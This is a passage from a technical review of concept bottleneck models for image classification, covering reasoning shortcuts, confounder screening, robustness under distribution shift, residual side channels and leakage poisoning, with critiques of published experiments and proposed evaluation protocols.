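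Raman and colleagues also offer a theorem about why correlated concepts allow this. Suppose there are r clues from other concepts, each present in at least a share β of images, and each implying the target concept with probability at least 1 − α. They state that some detector can then predict the target from the clues alone with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^r

With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the bound is 0.08, so the detector could be 92% accurate without using the target. But the bound depends on an assumption the theorem doesn't state about how the clues occur together, such as independence. Ten copies of the same clue are no more useful than one. If that clue is present in half the images and the target is equally likely to be present or absent in the other half, the error is 25% even when α is 0, while the formula gives 0.1%.

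Using the head to predict tail colour does no harm when only the background changes, because the head is still in the picture, but it would cause errors on a bird with an unfamiliar combination of head and tail. The same kind of training could also teach a detector for webbed feet to rely on water, and the detector would then fail on a duck in a field.

Training on more varied combinations of concepts made detectors more consistent in Raman and colleagues' experiments. Labels that mark where each concept appears also help. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) reports that a model trained on such labels located 83.8% of regions covering less than 1% of the image, while three other CBMs located 38.8–52.1%. Marking locations takes more work than giving a yes or no for each image.

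### When the training data allow several solutions

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, ask when training leads to the intended concepts and the intended head. They allow harmless differences, such as reordering the concepts or swapping "yes" and "no" for one of them, as long as the head compensates. A model that fits the training distribution perfectly but otherwise differs from the intended concepts or head has learned what they call a joint reasoning shortcut.

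In their main example, a model receives pictures of two handwritten digits and predicts whether the sum is odd. The training data include pairs that are both even, both odd, or odd then even, but never even then odd. The intended solution is to read the digits and add them. A shortcut is to record only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct answers for the three kinds of training pair (0, 0 and 1), but it gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

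With digits from 0 to 4 and a fixed, correct head, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts for the task of predicting whether a sum is odd. If the model also has to learn the head, there are about 100,000. Their main theorem states that if a task has no deterministic shortcuts, meaning ones that assign a definite concept value and label in every case, then every model that fits the training distribution perfectly has the intended concepts and head. The theorem assumes three things:

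- The image determines the true value of every concept.
- Those values determine the label.
- The head never gains confidence from uncertainty between concept values that lead to different labels.

More informative labels can rule out shortcuts. When the task was to predict the sum itself, which has no shortcuts, an ordinary CBM trained without concept labels recovered the digits almost perfectly.

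Concept labels determine what the scores mean, but they aren't enough when concepts are correlated, because the head can still use either of two concepts that always occur together. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on the biased odd-or-even task. The table gives F1 scores for the predicted labels, where 1 is perfect. "Labels for the head" means examples that pair the true concept values with the correct answer.

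| Extra supervision | Familiar kinds of pair | Even digit, then odd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels for the head | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

All four models look equally good on familiar data, so a test set from the same source as the training set would not reveal the shortcut.

In a CBM with CLIP scores, the phrases fix the concept scores before training, so only the head can learn a shortcut. If the CLIP scores for ears and setting were perfect, one training image of a dog indoors would rule out a head that uses only the setting, because the theorem applies only to models that fit the training data perfectly.

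But real scores are noisy, so a few counterexamples may not be enough. In the example with two features, 5% of the training photos are counterexamples, yet least squares still relies on the setting because the noisy core feature is less reliable than the setting. This example breaks the theorem's assumption that the image determines the concepts, at least if the image consists of only those two features.

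### Screening the set as a whole

One can test whether a concept set contains a hidden confounder by trying to predict the confounder from all the concept scores together. One has to do this separately within each class, because features that both follow the label are correlated across classes. In the two-feature example, even the core feature has a correlation of 0.64 with the setting across all the training photos, but the two are independent among dogs alone.

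The within-class test exposes the pair that slipped through before. Among dogs, "core + ½ setting" explains only 4.5% of the variance in the setting, and so does "core − ½ setting". A screen that rejects concepts above 10% would accept both, but together they explain 100%. A workable procedure is:

1. List the suspected confounders, such as setting, lighting, other objects and image source. The mistakes of a first model can suggest more.
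2. Label each confounder on a sample of images from every class, by hand or with a separate detector. The sample must include counterexamples such as indoor dogs, which may have to come from outside the training set.
3. Within each class, train a classifier to predict the confounder from all the concept scores. Test it on held-out images, since 50 scores can fit 40 images perfectly by chance.
4. If it clearly beats guessing, remove the concepts it relies on, replace them with more specific ones, or subtract the confounder's direction from every concept vector.
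5. Refit the head and repeat the test on the new set.
6. Measure the final model's accuracy on images where the confounder and the label disagree.

A positive result in step 3 shows that the head could use the confounder, but the head may not actually use it. A large set will nearly always contain some information about the setting, so whether the set is acceptable should depend on the result of step 6.

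Subtraction replaces c with c − (⟨c, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩)s. In the two-feature example, this turns both concepts into the core feature and restores test accuracy to 84%. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) takes a similar approach, splitting CLIP embeddings into 50 directions and removing those related to the background. This raised zero-shot accuracy by 22.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Subtraction works only for directions that someone has identified, and a setting may occupy several directions.

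The repeat test in step 5 is necessary because other concepts can replace the ones removed. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) removed background concepts such as "beach" and "forest" from a CBM for Waterbirds. When they refitted the head on the same photos, it used "water" and "bamboo" instead.

Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, found a similar problem with gender. Their CBM recognises activities such as frying from concepts that are mostly objects and places. It exaggerated the link between gender and activity almost as much as a classifier on the full embedding did. They tried removing the concepts that best predicted gender and, separately, those that a language model rated as biased. Neither worked well. After retraining,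 other concepts still conveyed information about gender.

Another option is to keep the concepts and reweight the training photos. Enouen and Galhotra use the scores of the unwanted concepts to estimate how common each photo's combination of background and label is, compared with how common it would be if the two were independent. In the two-feature example, photos where setting and label agree get a weight of 0.53 and the others get 10. This reweighting removes the correlation between setting and label, so least squares gives the setting a coefficient of zero even though it is still available. On Waterbirds, reweighting roughly doubled the CBM's accuracy on the worst group, but results varied widely between runs.

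Reweighting reduces the effective amount of labelled data because the result depends heavily on a few photos. With the weights above, 100 photos are about as informative as 19 equally weighted ones. A training set of 20 photos would contain one counterexample on average, and more than a third of such sets would contain none. Without a counterexample, no choice of weights can separate the setting from the label.

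## Testing robustness to distribution shift

A CBM's accuracy on new data should depend on what has changed. If nearly all the training dogs were outdoors and the new ones are indoors, the link between label and context has changed. A bottleneck should help in this case, provided its scores carry little information about the setting. If the new photos are blurry or were taken with a different kind of camera, the concepts themselves look different. The bottleneck offers no protection against this, because a detector for floppy ears can fail on such photos just as the embedding classifier can. If the new dogs are huskies, which have pointy ears, the link from concepts to label has changed. A head that learned to predict "cat" from pointy ears will misclassify them even with perfect detectors.

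Most published tests change the context, including two of the three by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar.

### Indoor cats and outdoor dogs

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar took the design of one test from Liang and Zou. The 1,700 training photos mostly show cats indoors and dogs outdoors. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs make up 0%, 1%, 7% or 13% of them, so at 1% there are 17 such photos. In Liang and Zou's version, these combinations make up half of the 576 test photos.

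Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained three kinds of head on either the concept scores or the full CLIP embedding, with ten random seeds. The heads were linear regression, a decision tree and nearest neighbours, which labels an image based on the most similar training images. The concept scores gave higher accuracy than the embedding with all three heads, and the gain was larger when the training set was more unbalanced.

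The baseline's error peak explains little of this result, because the training set has more than three times as many images as the embedding has dimensions. Nearest neighbours has no such peak because it has no weights to fit.

But the CBM had information that the baseline lacked. When the minority share is 0%, the labelled photos can't show whether the label depends on the animal or the setting, so any advantage must come from outside the training data, here from a list of concepts that describe animals. The 25 published candidates cover only body parts, fur and behaviour, so the hand check for concepts about the setting may not have removed anything. Even if it didn't, the list still provides the information that the label depends on the animal.

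One could give the embedding classifier similar information by subtracting the indoor–outdoor direction from every embedding before training. In the earlier two-feature example, the embedding classifier would then match a CBM with only the core concept. A zero-shot classifier also uses the information that the task is about cats and dogs, and it isn't trained on the biased dataset. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar report neither comparison.

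The choice of metric also matters, because average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can rank methods differently. Liang and Zou report both, where worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups (indoor cats, outdoor cats, indoor dogs and outdoor dogs). With a 1% minority share, the training method invariant risk minimisation raised average accuracy from 75.9% to 77.3% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 56.2% to 52.8%. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe their results only in terms of accuracy, so the CBM's gain on the worst group is unknown.

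### Twelve tasks with one class in the test set

The next experiment used three tasks whose test images show a class in a new context: dogs with shelves, trucks with airplanes, and horses with barns. Each task has four training sets, which differ in the contexts where that class appears. The CBM beat the embedding classifier in all 12 cases, typically by more than ten percentage points and in at least one case by a reported 50% or more.

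Each test set contains only one class. The cat–dog task is tested on 129 photos of dogs, and the other two tasks on 161 photos of trucks and 140 of horses. To study the effect of distance between contexts, Liang and Zou kept the test photos and the training cats fixed and changed only the training dogs. They measured distance by how often two contexts occur in the same images. As the training dogs' contexts changed from cabinets and beds to boats and surfboards, a standard image classifier's accuracy fell from 84% to 24%. Guessing would give 50%, so by the end the classifier must have been using the context.

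This design works for comparing training sets, but not for comparing models. With only dogs in the test set, accuracy is the share of dogs that the model recognises, and a program that always answers "dog" scores 100%. Suppose one model recognises 80% of the dogs and 60% of the cats in photos with shelves, while another recognises 65% of the dogs and 90% of the cats. The second is better on average, at 77.5% against 70%, but the first would score 15 points higher on this test.

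In the elephant–horse task, only one of the 13 candidate concepts, "mane", clearly suggests a horse, and most of the others describe elephants. A model that predicts "horse" whenever it detects no trunk or tusks would do very well on a test set of horses. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar report that the CBM identified the horse correctly with three of the four training sets, but we can't tell from this whether it would still recognise an elephant in a barn.

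The baseline was also close to its error peak, because Liang and Zou's cat–dog training sets have 400 images and the embedding has 512 dimensions. Under the least-squares formulas, an unpenalised embedding classifier multiplies the effect of label noise by about 4.6 at this size, compared with 1.07 for a head with 25 concepts. But this noise pushes accuracy towards 50%, so it can't explain a score far below that. If the largest gap was more than 50 percentage points, the baseline must have scored below 50% in that case, probably because it relied on misleading context.

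### Both classes under shift

*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of CBM on a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, and scored each class separately. The post-hoc CBM used a general bank of concepts, the label-free CBM used concepts from GPT-3, and the third CBM learned its own unnamed concept vectors. The table gives percent accuracy on the shifted data, first averaged over the classes and then for the worst class.

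| Model | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst class | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 94.7 | 92.8 | 61.1 | 42.5 |
| Linear probe | 80.4 | 65.3 | 54.1 | 44.7 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 84.5 | 73.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| CBM with learned concepts | 90.5 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 38.7 |
| Label-free CBM | 83.7 | 75.4 | 46.2 | 35.3 |

On MetaShift, all three CBMs beat the linear probe. If the task has two classes, as MetaShift's cat–dog task does, the averages imply that the probe got about 95% right on its better class and the CBMs between 92% and 96%. The CBMs therefore improved on the weaker class while losing little accuracy on the other, which a one-class test couldn't have shown. This result supports Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's claim better than their own 12 tasks do.

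It is weaker evidence that human concepts are the reason. The CBM with unnamed, learned concepts was the most robust of the three. Zero-shot CLIP did better than all of them and used no training labels.

On Waterbirds, all three CBMs did worse than the probe, though all four models were at least 97% accurate on data like the training set. Average accuracies below 50% on a two-class task mean that the CBMs were basing their predictions on the background. None of the three ways of building the concept set was designed to exclude backgrounds. The general bank and the language model could both supply background concepts, and training vectors to predict biased labels favors vectors that represent the background.

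### Changing the backgrounds of birds

The choice of concepts measurably affects accuracy. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) retrained a linear CBM to separate waterbirds from landbirds using only the concepts that describe birds. Accuracy rose by 13.3 and 13.1 percentage points on the two worst groups and by 3.8 points overall. Retraining with only background concepts lowered accuracy on those groups by 11.1 and 7.5 points. A second model with a different kind of head showed the same pattern. These comparisons change only the concept set, so an untuned baseline can't explain the differences.

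In a 2020 test, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each of the 200 species had its own type of background, such as a forest path. At test time, they shuffled the background types among the species. A standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the three kinds of CBM misclassified between 48.2% and 49.6%. On the original CUB photographs, the standard network was the most accurate of the four.

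Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, for example, so black wings appear against many backgrounds in the training photos. This weakens the correlation between concept and background but doesn't remove it. All birds of a species have the same concept labels, so in training, a background that predicts the species also predicts every attribute. The concept detectors seem to have relied on the background to some extent, since they got about 7% of the attributes wrong on the shuffled backgrounds, or eight out of 112 per bird, compared with about 3% on ordinary photographs.

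The CBMs also learned from concept labels that the standard network didn't have. Koh and colleagues trained another network, without a bottleneck, to predict both concepts and species, and it made the fewest errors on ordinary CUB photographs. They don't report its results on the changed backgrounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of the extra labels. They also warn against expecting an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

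### Medical images with reversed confounders

A later study, *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), includes the missing comparison. Its ten two-class tasks use chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In each training set, the positive cases come from one group of patients or one hospital and the negative cases from another. The test set has equal numbers of both classes and reverses this pairing, so a model that relies only on the patient group or hospital gets every case wrong.

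Their CBM, called KnoBo, works in three stages:

1. GPT-4 reads passages from medical literature and turns them into 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows "ground-glass opacity". Each new question also serves as a search query for more passages.
2. For each question, another language model reads the text that accompanies images in a separate collection and decides whether the concept is present. A linear detector learns from these answers. The X-ray collection has 377,110 images with clinical reports. No such collection existed for skin lesions, so GPT-4V wrote captions for 56,590 images.
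3. A linear head learns the labels from the concept scores. A penalty pushes each weight towards the sign that a language model expects from medical knowledge.

To find out how much the knowledge helps without the bottleneck, they also fine-tuned a network on the concept detectors' training data, then added an ordinary linear head. The table gives average accuracies in percent over five tasks of each kind.

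| Model | X-rays, same pattern as training | X-rays, reversed | Skin, same pattern as training | Skin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 91.9 | 52.1 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 89.9 | 51.4 |
| Concept data without a bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 88.9 | 59.1 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 70.5 |

After the reversal, KnoBo beats the linear probe by 28.1 points on the X-rays and 18.4 points on the skin images. The network without a bottleneck beats the probe by 24.4 points on the X-rays (87% of KnoBo's lead) and 7.0 points on the skin images (38%). Much of KnoBo's robustness therefore comes from the medical knowledge in the concept data. The bottleneck and its penalty add the remaining 3.7 points on the X-rays and 11.4 points on the skin images.

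LaBo was hardly more robust than the linear probe. It builds a separate concept set for each task from that task's confounded training images, while KnoBo uses one set for all X-rays and one for all skin images. LaBo also scores concepts with CLIP, whereas KnoBo trains detectors for them. When Yang, Gandhi and colleagues replaced those detectors with CLIP scores, KnoBo's average over ordinary and confounded tasks fell from 73.7% to 69.9% on X-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% on skin images.

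KnoBo still relies on confounders to some extent. Its average of 58.8% on reversed X-rays is not far above guessing. It scored 38.8% when the confounder was the patient's age and 45.3% when the confounder was the patient's position during the scan. The network without a bottleneck did better on age, at 53.8%. KnoBo's largest gain was on skin images from two hospitals, where it scored 77.5% and the linear probe scored 27.1%.

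KnoBo's robustness comes with lower accuracy when there is no confounder. On five ordinary skin datasets, KnoBo averaged 78.1% and the probe 82.8%. On ordinary X-rays, the difference was only 0.7 points.

### Images in which the concepts look different

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar used CINIC-10 for their third test. They trained on 750 images from CIFAR-10 and tested on ImageNet images of the same ten kinds of object. The CBM reached 78.8% and the embedding classifier 70.4%.

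Much of this gap could exist without any shift. By the least-squares formulas, fitting to 750 images without a ridge penalty multiplies the noise by about 3.2 for the baseline and by 1.07 for a head with 50 concepts. The CBM might therefore have led by eight points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images too. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar don't report that comparison for these models, so we can't tell whether the lead comes from robustness or from learning better with few labels. They also leave out zero-shot CLIP here. It gets about 91% on CIFAR-10, though CINIC-10's images may be harder.

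Choi and colleagues measured accuracy before and after a shift. They added corruptions such as noise and blur to CIFAR images, and for these tests they used a version of CLIP trained to resist small changes to its input. They also tested on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the lighting differs between hospitals. The table shows the change in average accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Camelyon17 |
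|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −9.2 | −11.4 | +1.6 |
| Post-hoc CBM | −9.9 | −14.5 | +0.6 |
| CBM with learned concepts | −6.5 | −11.5 | −2.0 |
| Label-free CBM | −14.0 | −16.2 | −2.4 |

The two CBMs with named concepts did worse than the probe on all three datasets. One would expect this if blur and noise affect the concept scores as much as they affect the rest of the embedding. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) studies the same kind of shift, but focuses on how image corruptions affect a CBM's interpretability.

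The probe in these experiments may have been badly trained. Before the shift, the CBM with learned concepts reached 83.9% on CIFAR-100, while the probe reached only 66.7%. Choi and colleagues describe their CBMs as linear functions of the embedding, and with so much training data a good probe should at least match any such model. A better probe could change some of the comparisons above, including the one on MetaShift, but the changes would be unlikely to favor the CBMs.

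### New combinations of familiar concepts

A detector can also fail when each concept looks normal but appears in an unfamiliar combination with others. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SUB* with 38,400 synthetic pictures of birds. They took 33 species from CUB and used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as giving a blue jay a yellow crown. To stop the generator from drawing an ordinary blue jay, they made it produce two pictures at once, one of the jay and one of another bird with the new attribute, and averaged the two wherever they were similar during the early steps of generation. They then filtered the results with a vision-language model and checked samples by hand. People recognised the new attribute 94.0% of the time.

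The original type of CBM, with its two stages trained separately, detected the new attribute in 40.8% of cases and still reported the old one in 48.4%. On ordinary CUB test photos, it was 95.9% accurate on the same attributes. This fits the earlier evidence that such detectors recognise the species and then output its usual attributes. Training on the labels of individual photos reduced detection of the new attribute to 32.8%.

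Bader and colleagues note that every CBM detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is a little harsh, because a detector that usually predicts "absent" misses most new attributes but also correctly drops most old ones. The best model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, detected 45.7% of the new attributes and dropped 87.2% of the old ones. The average of these two rates is 66.5% for this model and 46.2% for the original CBM, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 95.4% for people.

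CLIP-based CBMs need a different test, because CLIP gives similarities instead of yes-or-no answers. Bader and colleagues had CLIP choose among the possible values of an attribute, such as all the crown colours. ViT-B/32, the version Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar used for most of their results, chose the new value 39.2% of the time and the old one 26.9%. Random choice would pick the new value 9.3% of the time, and people picked it 92.4% of the time. So CLIP responds to the attribute in the picture, but it often picks the value that is usual for that kind of bird.

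These results cover concept scores but not labels, so a CBM could still name the species correctly from the other attributes. However, one argument for using concepts is that a person can recognise an unfamiliar animal from a new combination of familiar parts. A CBM can't do this if its detectors work only on familiar combinations.

### Concepts that stop predicting the label

None of these experiments isolates a change in how concepts relate to the label, such as a test set full of huskies, which are dogs with pointy ears. Neither a CBM nor an embedding classifier has any reason to be robust to such a change, but a CBM should be easier to repair. Someone who reads the head's weights can see that pointy ears count heavily towards "cat" and reduce that weight by hand. Refitting the head also takes few new labels. With ten concepts and 50 newly labelled photos, unpenalised least squares gives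 an error only about a quarter higher than noise and missing concepts alone would cause, whereas 50 photos can't determine the 512 weights of a probe.

Choi and colleagues developed a method, CONDA, that repairs a CBM without any new labels. It first guesses a label for each new image, using either the zero-shot classifier or the linear probe, whichever is more confident. It then makes three changes:

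1. It adjusts the concept vectors so that the scores of each class resemble those in the training data.
2. It refits the head to the guessed labels.
3. It adds a few new concept vectors to cover what the original set misses.

Adjusting the concept vectors helped most with corrupted images, and refitting the head helped most when the background changed. On MetaShift and Waterbirds, refitting the head alone did about as well as all three steps together. This suggests that the concept scores were still usable on these datasets and that the main problem was how the head weighted them.

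Adaptation raised the post-hoc CBM's accuracy from 32.0% to 60.7% on Waterbirds and from 84.5% to 93.7% on MetaShift. Zero-shot CLIP, which helps supply the guessed labels, scores 61.1% and 94.7% on the same images. The adapted CBMs mostly learned to imitate it. Adaptation made a CBM worse when it was already more accurate than the classifiers that supplied the guesses. For example, the CBM with learned concepts fell from 89.8% to 85.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This kind of adaptation can give an interpretable model the accuracy of a more robust one, but only when a more robust model is already available.

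### A protocol for testing robustness

A test should show whether the bottleneck itself makes a model more robust, as opposed to extra knowledge or a weak baseline. It could work like this:

1. Decide which link will change and keep the others as stable as possible. To test the effect of context, use the same kinds of animals and the same source of photos in new places.
2. Put every class in every test context, and report the worst-group accuracy as well as the average. The groups need to be large. With 144 photos per group and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error for one group is 3.3 points. If four groups are all equally easy, the lowest of the four results will still be about 3.4 points too low on average.
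3. Measure every model on unshifted test data too. A CBM that leads by eight points both with and without the shift is more accurate than the baseline, but the shift hasn't shown it to be more robust.
4. Give the embedding classifier a tuned penalty, as in the test for label savings, but tune every method only on data from the training distribution, because tuning on shifted photos would reveal which features to avoid.
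5. Give the baseline the same knowledge as the CBM. If someone removed concepts that describe the setting, subtract the setting's direction from the embeddings. If the concepts came from class names, include a zero-shot classifier. If the detectors learned from extra concept labels, train a network without a bottleneck on those labels.
6. Compare several concept sets with the same head, including one that contains context concepts and one made of random words. Select concepts using only the biased training data, since in practice nobody would have the shifted labels.
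7. Check the concept scores against human labels in each context. If they remain accurate but the predictions fail, the head is at fault. If "floppy ears" scores drop whenever a dog is indoors, a new head won't fully solve the problem.

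## What to do when the concepts do not cover the task

A CBM stops improving once its head has learned the best weights for its concept scores. In the earlier example with 50 concepts that miss 20% of the target, the CBM's risk levels off at 0.2, while the embedding classifier overtakes it at about 395 labelled examples and keeps improving.

Missing concepts can cause this, but so can noisy scores or a head of the wrong form, and each needs a different repair. Given plenty of class labels and a set of images with true concept values, one check is enough for each:

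1. For noisy scores, train the same linear head on the true concept values. If accuracy jumps, the scores are at fault.
2. For a head of the wrong form, train a small neural network on the true values. If it clearly beats the linear head, the linear form was too simple.
3. For missing concepts, compare that network with the embedding classifier. If it is still behind, the embedding contains something that the concepts leave out.

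The network should get the true values because it could exploit any information that leaks through the model's own scores.

Experiments in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* show that a CBM can score poorly because concepts are missing or because it predicts them badly. On AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, a network without a bottleneck reached 92.5% accuracy. A linear head on the true values of only nine concepts reached 76.2%, and a CBM that had to predict those nine reached 68.2%. Missing concepts therefore account for about 16 points of the gap and noisy concept scores for another eight. On the CUB birds dataset with 22 concepts, the three figures were 64.8%, 84.9% and 47.9%. The true concept values were enough to beat the unrestricted network, so improving the detectors should come before adding concepts. The 84.9% is optimistic, though, because it relies on CUB's species-level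 concept labels.

### Adding concepts, or adding a residual

If concepts are missing, the images that the embedding classifier gets right and the CBM gets wrong are a good source of ideas for new ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced a bank of 170 concepts, learned from labelled example images, with phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". This gave them 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes.

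They also tried another repair, the hybrid post-hoc CBM. After training the CBM, they froze it and fitted a second linear model on the full embedding to correct the CBM's errors. The final prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. The table gives accuracy in percent, or mean average precision for COCO-Stuff.

| Dataset | Original concepts | ConceptNet concepts | Original concepts plus residual | ConceptNet concepts plus residual | Embedding classifier |
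|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 | 87.4 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 69.1 | 70.1 |
| COCO-Stuff | 74.1 | 75.5 | 76.8 | 76.9 | 77.0 |

The new concepts closed about half of the gap to the embedding classifier. The residual closed nearly all of it, but this is less impressive than it looks because the CBM and the residual are both linear functions of the embedding, so their sum is just another linear probe. With a ridge penalty λ on the residual, this probe would work like the earlier one that starts from zero-shot weights, but start from the CBM's weights instead. Choosing λ by cross-validation should therefore give a model that relies on the concepts when labels are scarce and on the embedding when they are plentiful. Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't include such a penalty in their objective, though they suggest limiting the residual in future work.

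With this design, a user can switch the residual off and see what the concepts alone predict. But the residual doesn't make the model respond better when a person corrects its concepts. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) added a linear residual to post-hoc CBMs that already responded poorly to corrections. Accuracy rose slightly, but the response to corrections didn't change significantly.

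When labels are plentiful and nobody needs to read the concept scores, the plain embedding classifier is simpler than any of these repairs and at least as accurate on data like the training set.

### Feeding the head more than scores

A hybrid concept model gives the head extra inputs from the start, rather than correcting a finished CBM. These inputs are unnamed activations computed from the image, used alongside the concept scores, and the whole model is trained jointly. The head can then predict the label without using the concepts. When Opsahl and Antun rounded the concept predictions on CUB to yes or no, the ordinary CBM lost a lot of accuracy, but the accuracy of their hybrids barely changed.

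Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, put the extra capacity inside the concepts. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The head receives the mixture

p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

for every concept. If the model gives floppy ears a probability of 0.1 and a person can see that the ears are floppy, setting p to 1 replaces the mixture with c⁺. During training, the method makes such corrections at random for a quarter of the concepts, so that the head learns to use them.

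These vectors can encode much more than the concepts they are named after. When the model included only 28 of CUB's 112 concepts, a linear classifier on its vectors predicted the other 84 with 94.3% accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take this as a sign of interpretable representations, but it is equally a sign of leakage, because a vector named "white wings" should not encode the colour of the legs. Almudévar and colleagues similarly argue that concept embeddings tend to amplify leakage and may be less interpretable than ordinary scores.

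The gains in accuracy are large when concepts are missing. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared the designs on complete and reduced concept sets. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and concepts | Ordinary CBM | Hybrid | Concept embeddings | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, all 112 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 71.2 |
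| CUB, a quarter | 56.5 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 71.4 |
| AwA2, all 85 | 87.5 | 88.2 | 91.1 | 89.2 |
| AwA2, a tenth | 76.3 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 89.3 |
| CelebA (faces), 6 | 24.2 | 35.4 | 34.9 | 25.4 |

The hybrid beats the ordinary CBM by almost 16 points with a quarter of the CUB concepts, and by under three points with all of them.

### What comes back through the side channel

Residuals, unnamed activations and concept vectors are all side channels, which carry information from the image to the label while bypassing the named scores. An unrestricted side channel lets the model use features that the bottleneck had excluded, including spurious ones.

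In the earlier example of noisy ears and a misleading setting, a CBM that uses only ears gives them a weight of 0.5 and gets 84% right in both training and test. Its training errors are mostly animals with ambiguous ears, and the setting predicts their labels well. A residual fitted to those errors therefore adds 0.76 to the weight on the setting and takes 0.34 off the weight on ears. Training accuracy rises to 95%, but test accuracy falls to 5%. Even with a heavy penalty on the residual (λ = 1, with the squared error averaged over examples), training accuracy is 93% and test accuracy is 66%. Cross-validation on the training data would always select the residual.

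Yuksekgonul and colleagues found a milder form of this in MetaShift tasks with a known spurious concept, such as a dog next to every table. Removing that concept's weight and rescaling the others raised the plain CBM's accuracy by 9.3 points but the hybrid's by only 5.8, presumably because the residual still encoded the dog. In their user study, where 30 people chose which concepts to remove, accuracy rose by 9.9 points for the plain CBM and 9.4 for the hybrid. Those models used the larger ConceptNet banks, which may have left less for the residual to learn.

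### Leakage poisoning

Side channels also interfere with corrections when images differ from the training images. Suppose a photo of a bird is full of random black and white pixels and an expert corrects every concept by hand. The head of an ordinary CBM then receives the same input as it would for a clean photo. In a hybrid or concept embedding model, the side channel is still computed from the noisy photo, so the head also receives values unlike those it was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

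They trained each model on clean images, then added noise to the test images and corrected randomly chosen concepts. When the concept embedding model used only a quarter of the CUB concepts, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced its accuracy from 74.4% to 24.1% before any corrections. Once all the concepts were correct, ordinary CBMs were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but concept embedding models remained well below their clean accuracy. Most of the models with side channels often did worse than a classifier given only the corrected concepts.

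Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept vector into a fixed part, the same for all images, and a part computed from the image. It multiplies the second part by 1 − H(p), where H is the entropy of the concept's probability in bits. This keeps 92% of the image-specific part at p = 0.99, about 53% at p = 0.9, and none at p = 0.5. Training also randomly drops image-specific parts and penalises the head's mistakes when it uses only the fixed parts. On the noisy images, MixCEM reached 29.7% before corrections. With corrections on the reduced AwA2 set, it beat concept embeddings by up to a reported 48%.

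This gate detects images that make the concepts uncertain, but a misleading background may not make them uncertain. For example, a sharp photo of an indoor dog with obvious floppy ears would open the gate almost fully, even if the background were misleading. In a test with shuffled bird backgrounds and missing concepts, MixCEM still beat its closest competitor by more than ten points after all corrections were made. With the full concept set and no corrections, however, a model built on fixed concept vectors did better than MixCEM.

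Corrections can even do harm on ordinary images. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the risk after the corrections, with the side channel unchanged, and R_∅ is the risk before them. Suppose a dog has the target value 1, the detector scores its floppy ears at 0.4, and the residual has learned to add the missing 0.6. Correcting the ears to 1 gives a prediction of 1.6, so the squared error rises from 0 to 0.36.

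*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* addresses this by modelling scores and residuals as jointly Gaussian, so that correcting a score also shifts the residuals correlated with it. If the 0.6 had reliably offset low ear scores, the correction would shrink it towards zero. This adjustment helps only as far as the model has learned the correlations. With the nine AwA2 concepts, the design reached 91.8%, compared with 68.4% for the same kind of model without residuals.

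### Measuring how much the side channel decides

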